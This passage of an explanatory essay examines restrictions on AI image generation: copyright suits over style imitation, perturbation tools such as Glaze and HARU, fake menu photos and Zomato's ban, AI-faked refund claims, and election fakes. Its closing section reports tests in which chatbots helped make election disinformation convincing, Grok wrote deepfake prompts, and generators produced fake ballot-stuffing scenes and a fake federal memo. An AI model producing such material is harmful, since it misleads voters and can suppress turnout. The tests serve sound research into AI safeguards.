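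Midjourney has also asked the judge to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, relying on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. That reading would preserve the rule from *Grokster*. The motion was still pending in the autumn. If the studios win the case, hosted services will have to block or license famous characters, as some already do, but an artist with a distinctive style and no distinctive characters would gain little.

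In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but abandoned much of its claim during the trial. It dropped its complaint about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. It also dropped its complaint about generated pictures because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty accepted the block had "substantially achieved" what it could have won on that complaint. So a narrow restriction met a rights holder's demand without the generator being withdrawn. But Stability could block prompts only on services it controlled, and blocking particular prompts may miss others that produce similar pictures.

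The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty agreed that the model stores no copies of its photographs, but argued that making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge disagreed, though she did find some trade mark infringement because Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question, which she called novel and important (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*), and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

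A victory for Getty could make it unlawful to supply a model in Britain if training it there would have infringed copyright. That would be far broader than a restriction on one use, because it would affect people who make birthday cards with the model as much as people who imitate photographers.

Getty is also suing Stability in California over more than 12 million photographs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) shows that Stability asked the court to dismiss every claim except the main copyright claim. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that most of those claims survived. The California case could produce a ruling on training, which the British case couldn't.

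### Names, opt-outs and licences

Companies have begun to restrict the copying of artists' styles without waiting for the courts. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it said the generator would refuse requests for the style of a living artist. Users still turned their holiday photographs into images resembling stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI explained that the rule covered individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles.

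The distinction between a living artist's style and a studio's is easy to enforce, since a filter only needs a list of names, but it's hard to defend in the case of Studio Ghibli. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed most of its best-known films, is alive, and a user who can't ask for his style can ask for Ghibli's and get much the same picture. Treating a studio's style differently makes some sense, because hundreds of people contribute to it and no single livelihood depends on it. But the distinction would leave an illustrator who works alone under a studio name unprotected.

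Refusing prompts that name an artist also blocks some legitimate requests. A teacher can't show a class how two living painters might treat the same street, and an artist can't ask for a draft in her own style. These losses are small compared with those from over-blocking medical or historical pictures, because the user can still get a picture of the same subject.

Opt-outs put the burden on the artist. In the EU, an artist can opt out of commercial data mining by reserving her rights, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. But people repost illustrations without the notice on sites the artist doesn't control, and opting out today doesn't change a model trained last year.

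A rights holder can also opt out of having a generator depict its characters. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025, the app could depict characters unless their owners objected. Rights holders protested, and within days the company promised them more control, closer to an opt-in system. Opting out is easier for a large studio, which has staff to submit a list of characters, than for an illustrator, who may never learn that the option exists.

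Under a licence, the provider pays for permission or gives something else in return. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, but without actors' faces or voices. OpenAI has since closed Sora, its video generator, so the deal is better evidence of what a studio will agree to than of how such licences work over time. It also shows that a rights holder may want to allow a use on its own terms rather than stop it.

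Disney could sell this permission because nobody else can legally grant it. A painter has much less to sell, since a developer that has lawfully obtained its training pictures doesn't need her consent to imitate her style. She can license her pictures, or approve an official adapter and take a share of the revenue, but she'd be competing with free imitations.

### Styles without names

Blocking artists' names doesn't stop anyone who can describe a picture. Instead of naming an illustrator, a user can type "flat teal and rust shapes, thick white outlines, dry-brush texture, animals in human clothes". A user who can't find the words can upload one of the illustrator's pictures to a chatbot and ask it to describe the technique. Users can also give the generator the picture as a reference, or load an adapter trained on the illustrator's work.

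Researchers have shown most clearly with characters that a generator can copy something the prompt doesn't name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. Most styles would need a longer description, because many artists use teal and rust but few famous characters are plumbers.

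A provider could instead check whether the finished picture is too close to an artist's work. The check needs a measure of style that ignores the subject, or it would match the illustrator's fox to every other painting of a fox. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built one for *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They collected about half a million pictures with thousands of style labels, such as the names of artists and movements. They then trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with the same label get similar lists whatever they depict. To compare pictures with lists a and b, the program calculates:

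style similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

This is useful for ranking pictures by resemblance, but it doesn't show where imitation begins. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding test, checking first whether a classifier could recognise an artist from a whole set of works, and then whether it attributed sets of generated pictures to the same artist. With simple prompts, the generators of the time copied the styles of only about a fifth of the 372 prolific artists in the study. This offers some reassurance to artists whose styles generators copy poorly, but only until someone trains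 an adapter on their work.

The number of artists makes a style filter much less practical. Imagine a register of 10,000 protected styles and a detector so good that, for any one style, it wrongly matches only 1 unrelated picture in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent picture matches at least one style is:

1 − (0.9999)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The filter would refuse most innocent pictures. A provider could set a stricter threshold, but then real imitations that differed slightly from the original would pass. The provider also can't tell from any score whether the user is a stranger, a student doing an exercise or the illustrator herself.

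### Changing the pictures before anyone can copy them

Artists can also try to protect their own pictures with a protective perturbation, a faint change made before publication that disrupts AI models which learn from the picture or edit it. The best-known tool is Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described in 2023 in *Glaze: Protecting Artists from Style Mimicry by Text-to-Image Models*. It works as follows:

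1. The program picks a style very different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's.
2. It makes a temporary copy of her painting in that style.
3. It changes the pixels of her original slightly, again and again, until a neural network's numerical description of it resembles the description of the temporary copy. A limit on visible change keeps the painting looking almost the same to people.
4. The artist publishes the altered original. Anyone who fine-tunes a generator on it should teach the generator the wrong style.

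Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results. The tool disrupted imitation in more than 92% of cases under normal conditions and in more than 85% when the imitator tried certain countermeasures.

Newer tools protect single pictures from being turned into video. *Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that video generators produce badly distorted results when given a picture but no text. Its perturbation weakens the prompt's influence inside the model and strengthens that of the visual material, so the model behaves somewhat as if it had received no prompt. It also pushes the model's internal description of the photograph towards that of a plain black image. In the resulting video, subjects warp and drift from frame to frame, whatever the user asked for.

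That protects the owner from harmless videos as well as harmful ones. A fashion photographer may want clients to animate a dress but not to undress the model. Yajima, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HARU*, tried to block only the harmful videos, which makes their method a use-specific restriction inside the photograph itself. The owner lists some harmful actions and some acceptable ones. For each phrase, the program measures how strongly the words affect the developing video, with and without the perturbation:

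ratio = strength with the protected photograph ÷ strength with the original

It then searches for a perturbation that minimises:

average ratio for harmful phrases + 0.5 × average penalty for acceptable phrases

The penalty is (1 − ratio)² if the ratio is below 1, and zero otherwise. This rewards weakening "mouth bleeding" and penalises weakening "waving". The program makes 50 rounds of small changes and can shift each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. It concentrates on the early steps of noise removal and the early layers of the network, where the phrases most affect whether an action occurs.

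HARU reduced the rate of harmful videos by an average of 30.0 percentage points across two open-weight video models. The rate at which the models followed acceptable instructions fell by only 2.8 points.

| Model and protection | Harmful action appeared | Acceptable action appeared |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, none | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| CogVideoX, Anti-Prompt | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| CogVideoX, HARU | 11.1% | 63.3% |
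| Wan2.2, none | 42.2% | 80.0% |
| Wan2.2, Anti-Prompt | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Wan2.2, HARU | 17.8% | 74.4% |

On Wan2.2, Anti-Prompt stopped nearly all the harmful actions, but it also stopped most of the acceptable ones. HARU's selectivity is impressive, although the test was small. Yajima and colleagues used 15 synthetic photographs of people and three actions that they treated as harmful, one of which was a thumbs-down, so each rate for harmful actions comes from 45 videos. An AI model judged the videos, and it agreed with a human judge on 79% of a sample. The simulated abuser also used the video model for which the owner had prepared the photograph, but real owners can't know in advance which model an abuser will use.

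HARU was tested on harmful video made from personal images, not on the imitation of style, and its success may not carry over. It interferes with an instruction applied to one picture. Someone imitating an illustrator instead trains a model on many of her pictures, then gives it a harmless instruction such as "a badger in a bakery".

Perturbations in general have not proved durable. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and similar tools and found that simple methods, such as adding a little noise and then enlarging the picture with an off-the-shelf AI tool, largely restored the ability to imitate. Designers can improve the next version, but the artist can't update pictures that other people have already saved, and an imitator can wait for better removal tools. Unprotected copies of her earlier work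 may also still be online. A perturbation may discourage a casual imitator and has no downside for the public, but an artist shouldn't rely on it to protect her income.

### What artists lose and buyers gain

The best evidence on income comes from online freelancing sites, where economists can compare jobs that image generators can do with jobs they can't. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after the new generators arrived. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) estimated that affected freelancers' monthly earnings from such work fell by about 9%. Both studies cover early generators, which were much worse than today's, so the current effect could be larger. But freelance sites handle many small, standard jobs, so the figures may not apply to illustrators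 with regular publishers.

Surveys produce higher numbers. In early 2024, 26% of the illustrators who answered a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work have more reason to answer, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them.

Buyers gained when a large online image marketplace began to accept AI-made pictures, according to Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). They had more pictures to choose from and sales rose, though some sellers who didn't use AI left. Some artists gain too. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Zhou and Lee examined more than four million works on an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work, and viewers became more likely to mark it as a favourite.

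None of this isolates the effect of imitating a particular artist. A café that generates its logo instead of hiring a designer takes work from designers without copying anybody's style. If most commissions are lost this way, even a perfect ban on style imitation would restore few of them.

The closest evidence on imitation comes from writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by trained writers. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the AI had only been given a prompt, but preferred the AI versions when the model had been fine-tuned on the author's books. If the same is true of images, an adapter trained on one illustrator's work threatens her more than a general generator trained on her work among many others'.

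### Is imitation a harm worth restricting?

The artists object to the scale of the imitation as well as the resemblance. A human imitator needs years to learn a style and then hours for each picture, whereas a generator can make one in seconds. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing in *Andersen*, wrote in comments to the Copyright Office that companies had taken almost all of her work "without our consent, credit or compensation" (quoted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*).

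Imitation can also damage an artist's name. By September 2022, about 93,000 of the Stable Diffusion prompts collected by one website included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes. He worried that searches for his work would soon return mostly pictures he hadn't painted. Clumsy imitations can fill those search results as well as good ones can, if they carry his name.

In 2025 the Copyright Office accepted part of the argument about scale, writing that imitation of style may affect a creator's market even when no generated picture closely resembles a particular work. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* objects that this reasoning appears neither in the Copyright Act nor in controlling case law. Two federal judges in California considered similar arguments about books in June 2025 and disagreed. William Alsup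 compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Vince Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a schoolchild can't produce countless competing works in almost no time.

Chhabria describes the market more convincingly, but he doesn't explain how a legislator should write the rule. A right in style would apply to human illustrators unless the law exempted them. It would also benefit only those who could afford to enforce it. Disney, with a well-known house style and many lawyers, could do so more easily than the maker of the fox detective. Young animators who trained by copying Disney films might be among the first to receive cease-and-desist letters.

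A law could restrict style copying only when it is done with AI. That would exempt illustrators who work by hand, but many illustrators now use AI for backgrounds or rough drafts, so the law would still cover some human artists' work. Illustrators who hadn't used AI would have to prove it whenever their work resembled someone else's. A style detector couldn't help them, since it measures resemblance and not how someone made the picture.

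Rules about names avoid most of these difficulties. A law could forbid companies to advertise a generator or an adapter with a living artist's name unless the artist agrees, and require hosted services to refuse prompts that use such names. Human painters could still imitate anyone, and users could still describe teal and rust shapes with white outlines. The law would protect Rutkowski's name much better than the illustrator's commissions, because a client who wants her look cheaply doesn't need to use her name. To protect her commissions, legislators would have to regulate training or the sale of adapters made from one artist's work. Such a rule could depend on whose pictures somebody copied, which a court can establish from records, rather than on how similar two pictures look.

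## Can fake menu photos and other deceptive selling be restricted?

Hardly anyone defends advertising a meal that the kitchen can't make, whereas people disagree about whether imitating an artist's style is wrong. Consumer law in many countries already forbids such advertising. It is still hard to restrict because, as with the bowl of ramen, the picture looks the same whether or not the meal matches it.

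### Dishes and shops that don't exist

Early AI menus were often absurd. Gazetteer SF reports that in 2023 an Uber Eats customer found a New York pizzeria whose menu pictures showed dessert pies, because "pie", a local word for pizza, had led the AI to generate the wrong food. 404 Media's *Ghost Kitchens Are Advertising AI-Generated Food on DoorDash and Grubhub* describes a more serious practice, in which dozens of ghost kitchens (delivery-only restaurants) advertised cheesesteaks and pasta dishes that looked nothing like the food they sold.

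OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used to Deceive Food Delivery Consumers in China*, a summary of news reports from November 2025, describes delivery merchants who used AI pictures and video to create fake storefronts as well as fake dishes. This misled customers about how good and how popular the businesses were.

By 2026, AI pictures of food were common enough in North America to have a nickname, "food slop". *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes a post, viewed 2.8 million times, about New York sidewalk signs showing impossibly perfect croissant sandwiches. The owners of a San Francisco restaurant that opened in May used AI pictures on a temporary menu because they were starting their first restaurant while caring for three children under five. Reddit users compared their focaccia to a loofah. OECD's *AI-Generated Food Images on Menus Cause Consumer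 Backlash and Economic Harm* records similar reactions in Canada.

The menu photos that attract the most ridicule probably deceive the fewest people, because customers can see that they are fake. A believable photo of a burger slightly larger than the one the restaurant serves would mislead more customers and attract less attention.

### Why the generator's maker can't tell

Advertisers faked food long before AI. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled against an advertiser whose television commercial seemed to show shaving cream softening sandpaper. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass, and the advertiser had presented this mock-up as proof of what the product could do. The Court said advertisers could film mashed potato in place of ice cream if they weren't using the potato to prove anything about the ice cream.

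Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor whom Sataua interviewed, makes a similar distinction for menus. A picture can be deceptive if a reasonable customer would take it as a claim about what the food contains or how good it is, but probably isn't if it only shows the general kind of thing on sale. The same generated picture of a croissant could therefore be lawful in one café and unlawful in another, depending on what each café bakes and how it presents the picture.

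The generator receives the same prompt from both cafés, so its provider has the problem that Andrew Ng described with fake reviews. A delivery app has much better information. When Zomato, one of India's two largest delivery apps, turned against AI dish pictures in August 2024, its chief executive, Deepinder Goyal, cited customer complaints, higher refund rates and lower ratings, according to Storyboard18. Generator providers don't have those records. Invented storefronts should be even easier to expose, because the app sends a courier to the real address for every order.

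### Zomato's ban

In late 2023 Zomato and its main rival, Swiggy, both gave restaurants AI tools for making dish pictures. On 18 August 2024 Zomato announced a ban on AI-generated dish pictures, while Swiggy continued to allow them. Zomato enforced the ban by running its own detection software on new and existing pictures and threatening to delist restaurants that broke the rule. *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes* (Dai, Li and Telang, 2026) used the difference between the two platforms' policies to estimate the ban's effect on sales.

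Dai and colleagues bought purchase records for March 2024 to February 2025 from a market-research company. They kept 9,723 customers who had ordered before the ban, each of whom they could follow across both apps. These customers ordered from 30,836 restaurant listings on Zomato and 27,894 on Swiggy.

Comparing Zomato's sales before and after the ban would not be enough, because holidays and weather also affect how often people order. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

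effect = (Zomato after − Zomato before) − (Swiggy after − Swiggy before)

Swiggy's change in orders estimates how Zomato's orders would have changed without the ban. If a festival adds eight orders on each app, subtracting Swiggy's change from Zomato's removes the festival's effect. This works only if orders on the two apps would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the ban didn't affect Swiggy.

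Before the ban, the average Swiggy restaurant received only 0.0525 orders a week from the sampled customers, because the sample was a tiny fraction of all customers. Relative to Swiggy restaurants, Zomato restaurants gained 0.00544 orders a week, or 10.4% of that average. Their relative gain in revenue was 9.3%. Orders from first-time customers rose by 11.5% and orders from returning customers by 8.1%, which would make sense if customers had become more willing to trust an unfamiliar menu.

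To investigate why, Dai and colleagues collected about 86,000 dish pictures from restaurants in Kolkata after the ban. Three AI-image detectors scored Swiggy's pictures 15% to 29% higher on average than Zomato's. The researchers then repeated the sales comparison with different groups of Swiggy restaurants. If customers were avoiding AI pictures, Zomato's advantage should be largest against the Swiggy restaurants with the most AI-like pictures and disappear against those that show identical pictures on both apps. The ranges in the table are 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

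| Swiggy restaurants in the comparison | Zomato's relative gain in weekly orders per restaurant | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kolkata: least AI-like third | 0.012 | −0.004 to 0.029 |
| Kolkata: middle third | 0.023 | 0.000 to 0.047 |
| Kolkata: most AI-like third | 0.027 | 0.006 to 0.048 |
| Kolkata: 21 with different pictures on each app | 0.051 | 0.013 to 0.089 |
| Kolkata: 84 with identical pictures on both apps | −0.001 | −0.021 to 0.019 |
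| Eight cities: all restaurants | 0.017 | 0.012 to 0.023 |
| Eight cities: 81 with different pictures | 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| Eight cities: 264 with identical pictures | 0.009 | −0.003 to 0.022 |

The estimates follow the expected order, which supports the idea that customers care about authenticity. But the ranges are wide, and the top and bottom thirds in Kolkata could easily differ by chance. For restaurants with identical pictures, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the eight-city average of 0.017.

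### New orders or moved orders?

The ban probably did affect Swiggy, because many customers have both apps. If each app started with 100 orders and five moved from Swiggy to Zomato after the ban, Zomato would have 105 and Swiggy 95, with no increase in total orders. The formula above would give a 10% gain, because it adds Swiggy's loss of five orders to Zomato's gain of five. If all of the estimated 10.4% came from such moves, Zomato's own orders would have risen by only about 5%.

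Dai and colleagues report some switching of this kind. Before the ban, 3.67% of customers who had used only Swiggy in one month used Zomato the next. After the ban, 4.56% did. The share switching in the other direction hardly changed, from 6.37% to 6.49%. The extra 0.89 percentage points a month would add up to about 5% of Swiggy-only customers over six months if none went back, so switching could explain a good part of the result.

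The paper's robustness checks mostly address other doubts. Before the ban, order trends on the two apps did not differ significantly. The number of dishes per order didn't change, which is evidence against two-for-one promotions as the cause, but not against free delivery. The effect also held in comparisons with cheap, expensive, low-rated and high-rated Swiggy restaurants.

One check seems more relevant because it keeps only restaurants that sell on a single app, and the effect remains. But it still includes customers who use both apps, and they can switch from a café that is only on Swiggy to one that is only on Zomato.

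The comparison with identical pictures is more useful. If customers had left Swiggy altogether, restaurants with the same pictures on both apps should also have lost Swiggy orders, but there is no sign of this in Kolkata. Wide margins of error weaken that evidence, and even a precise estimate would only show why customers moved, not whether they bought more food in total. The researchers had each customer's orders from both apps, so they could have tested for a change in the total, but none of their regressions does. In the unadjusted figures, orders per restaurant fell slightly on both apps after the summer.

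The companies' accounts also cast doubt on the estimate. Dai and colleagues reproduce them in an appendix to show that their sample is representative. Between April–June and October–December 2024, Zomato's reported food-delivery revenue grew by 7.0% and Swiggy's by 7.5%. In the sample, growth was about 11% for Zomato and 5% for Swiggy. The accounts include advertising and subscription income, and customers who joined after the ban, so they don't refute the estimate. But a 9% relative gain across the whole of Zomato should show up in them to some extent, and it doesn't.

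The effect of removing the pictures is also hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. Major Indian newspapers covered the ban, and Reddit discussions of AI food on Swiggy increased after it. This gave Zomato free advertising as the honest app and Swiggy a reputation for fakes. The study counts the ban as starting on 18 August, but Storyboard18 reports that the policy took effect on 16 September, so for some weeks customers were responding partly to an announcement. Zomato also offered restaurants discounted photo shoots at 4,000 to 5,000 rupees (roughly $50 to $60), and better photographs may have raised sales by themselves.

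A Zomato executive, Rakesh Ranjan, said at the time that AI pictures were not yet widespread on the app. If one restaurant in ten was using them, those restaurants' orders would have had to double after the pictures were removed to raise the average by 10%. A general gain in trust seems a more plausible explanation, and it would depend heavily on publicity about the ban. A third app that copied the ban a year later might gain much less, and if every app had a ban, none would gain customers from its rivals.

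The study shows fairly well that the ban didn't hurt Zomato. This matters because an app has little reason to police its menus if it expects to lose sales by doing so. The study doesn't measure whether customers were deceived less often. Zomato's refund and complaint rates from before and after the ban, which the company already has, would be better evidence of that than its sales.

### Ban, label or require an accurate picture

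A ban on AI pictures is simple to state, but it also stops an honest café from using an accurate AI picture of its croissant. In India, a small restaurant under such a ban had to pay for a discounted photo shoot or show fewer pictures on its menu. The ban also doesn't cover misleading pictures made with a camera and ordinary editing software.

Malaysia's consumer ministry says food businesses must state clearly when a picture is AI-generated, according to The Star's *KPDN*. For misleading advertisements, individuals can be fined up to 100,000 ringgit or jailed for up to three years, and companies can be fined up to 250,000 ringgit. The ministry had received no specific complaints about AI pictures on delivery apps at the time, so the rule was largely untested.

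An "AI-generated" label lets the café keep using its croissant picture, but it doesn't tell customers what they want to know, which is whether the food will look like the picture. Libby O'Neill, an advertising lawyer quoted by Sataua, says that such a label "does not correct a false impression about what is actually being sold". At least one soup picture on Swiggy that looked AI-generated was labelled "Representative", which is no more useful to customers deciding what to order.

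DoorDash, the largest American delivery app, has a rule that targets the actual harm more closely. According to its *Common Reasons for Rejected Menu Photos*, pictures must show "the actual item served, not an idealized or generic version", with a realistic portion. That would cover camera tricks as well as AI-generated images. DoorDash also rejects pictures that appear to be AI-generated.

Yet DoorDash also provides its own AI tools, which have altered millions of photos. They can replace the background, change the lighting and "re-plate" the dish. Chain Store Age reports that one of the tools is meant to preserve the food exactly as it appears. It is sensible to treat changes to the setting differently from changes to the food, and an accuracy rule can do that, while a ban on all AI pictures can't. But DoorDash profits when an attractive picture leads to an order, so it isn't a neutral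 judge of how much improvement is too much.

An accuracy rule is harder to enforce than a ban, because a detector can't compare a picture with a meal. But an app could do most of the enforcement with the customer complaints it already collects. After several customers complain that a dish "looked nothing like the photo", the app could hide the photo and ask the restaurant for a new one. This would catch frauds only after a few customers had paid for them, but refunding those meals would cost little, and restaurants with accurate photos would rarely be asked to replace them.

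Existing advertising law sets the same standard of accuracy and also covers restaurants that don't use an app. It works best against large chains, because many people see their menus and they can afford penalties. Few customers will sue a small restaurant over one meal, and Malaysia's ministry suggests leaving a low rating as one remedy.

### When the customer fakes the picture

Buyers can deceive sellers with the same tools. In November 2025 a customer sent pictures and video to Gao, an online crab seller in Suzhou, China, and said that six of his eight crabs had arrived dead. She paid him 195 yuan (about $27), then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs in his photos and videos didn't match. Police found that he had faked the video with AI, and he spent eight days in detention, according to China Daily (2025).

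Most sellers are less successful. The same article describes a fruit shop in Jiaxing that films every package before dispatch. When buyers sent pictures of rotten and insect-infested fruit, the shop complained to the platform, with its videos as evidence. The platform rejected the complaint, and its service centre said it couldn't determine whether AI had made the pictures. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan, too little to open a fraud case.

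American sellers have encountered the same trick. The head of Boll & Branch, which sells expensive bedding, noticed that a supposed tear in a customer's photos didn't look like fraying cotton, and one of the photos still had an AI watermark (Modern Retail, *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*, 2026). Digiday reports that staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back.

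Nobody knows how common AI-faked refund claims are in the United States. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites an estimate that 9% of the $850 billion in goods Americans returned in 2025 involved fraud, but found no credible figure for the share that used AI. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* reports that Forter, which sells fraud prevention, calls AI damage claims the fastest-growing kind of return abuse. Forter has an interest in saying so, and a fast-growing kind of abuse can still be rare.

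A generator's provider is no better placed to spot this kind of deception than it is with fake menu photos, because a food-safety trainer also needs pictures of mouldy oranges. The marketplace can see the order, the buyer's history and the seller's evidence, but the Chinese cases show that this information isn't enough if the marketplace has little reason to use it.

For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. Many Chinese platforms grant refunds without requiring the buyer to return the goods, which saves postage on cheap or perishable items. The platform settles the complaint quickly and keeps the customer happy, while the merchant usually bears the loss. One fruit seller makes about one yuan on an order, so disputing a claim costs far more than paying it. Other merchants pay because a bad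 review would lose them several sales. One platform worker said there was no reward for identifying fraud.

### Can anyone recognise the fakes?

Merchants in those interviews asked for detection tools, and OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have launched some. The results of the best test of such tools on this kind of picture, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), are not encouraging. The study used 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in disputes, such as spoiled food, torn clothes, dented cars and parcels on doorsteps, and 1,200 fake counterparts made with six generators. It tested 136 untrained people, four general AI models and three specialised detectors on the pictures.

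| Who judged | Real photos wrongly called fake | Fakes caught, all six generators | Fakes caught, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Four general AI models (average) | 0% | 44.1% | 5.9% |
| Best specialised detector | 2.5% at most | 9.2% | 11.0% |

Suppose 1,000 customers send pictures of spoiled food and 50 of the pictures are fake. If a shop's staff judged them by eye and had the same error rates as people did on that category, they would reject about 350 of the 950 honest claims and catch about 30 of the fakes. The average AI model, at its own error rates, would reject no honest claims and catch 22 fakes, or three if the fraudsters all used Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Fakes from the newer generators released since then are unlikely to be easier to spot.

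A real shop could do better than the participants, who saw one picture at a time, with no order history and no way to zoom in. People were also good at noticing when a scene made no sense. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served beside fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models classified it as real with high confidence. Gao used similar reasoning to catch her customer, because she knew which crabs she had packed.

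That suggests checking the claim rather than the image. Zhang and colleagues report that merchants ask for more angles or a video, offer a replacement instead of money, or request the goods back. People making false claims often refuse these requests, they report. Machine-readable marks help when a careless fraudster leaves one in place. Video is a weaker check than it used to be, as the crab case shows, but a live call in which staff choose what the customer does next is still much harder to fake than a photo or recorded video.

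These checks also burden honest customers, who must photograph a leaking carton from three sides for a two-dollar refund. A marketplace can limit the burden by accepting small first claims without question and asking for a call only when the amount is large or an account keeps reporting damage. Merchants can't do this well on their own, because each sees only its own orders. A marketplace that had to pay part of every false refund would have a reason to screen claims for them.

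## Can political fakes be restricted without catching satire and news?

Many political pictures are not meant to show something that happened, so nobody can check them against a real event the way a customer can compare a menu photo with the meal. Whether such a picture misinforms anyone depends on its caption, its audience and when it appears.

### A joke, an illustration and a lie

In 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared an AI-made image of Kamala Harris in communist uniform with his millions of followers. He wrote that she vowed to be a communist dictator and asked whether people could believe she wore that outfit. As satire, the image was a reply to Harris's warnings that Donald Trump wanted to be a dictator. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* described many pictures of this kind, including one of a moustached Harris in communist dress, as too cartoonish for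 even a naive viewer to take seriously. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) used the image Musk had shared as a news illustration, with a caption explaining what it was. If someone cropped the image, removed the joke and posted it in a group for Cuban exiles as a photograph from a private rally, they would be using the same picture to make a false claim.

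The harm a fake can do also depends on timing. A fake notice that a polling station has moved is harmless in a training course in March, but on election morning it could keep people from voting.

News organisations can't always tell when an image is fake. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed a man named Pretti, an AI-made still showed him on his knees with a pistol pointed at his head. Mainstream media and at least one American lawmaker circulated it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. The shooting was real, and only the details were false. A law that punished only deliberate deception would not cover people who shared the picture in good faith, while a law that didn't require intent would make editors liable for honest mistakes.

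### Six generators, tested twice

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, avoided the hardest cases when it tested AI tools in 2026 by asking for pictures that would support well-known falsehoods about how elections run. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, explains the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

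The testers first asked chatbots how to make such content convincing, and all of them helped. They then asked for a hundred prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator. Most chatbots refused, saying this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts, and noted that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. In a later run it wrote them again without giving that reason.

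In the spring, all six image generators in the study produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) lists an invented raid on a voter registration drive, a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and a fake federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. When the testers repeated the requests in October, only one company showed real improvement (Ahmed and Doyle, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Two companies made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest changed little (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026).

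| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The Meta result is weak evidence by itself. Generators and their filters can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so one refusal in April and one success in October don't prove that the company relaxed its rules. The tests also didn't include requests for satire, so they can't show whether the one improved generator now blocks more of it.

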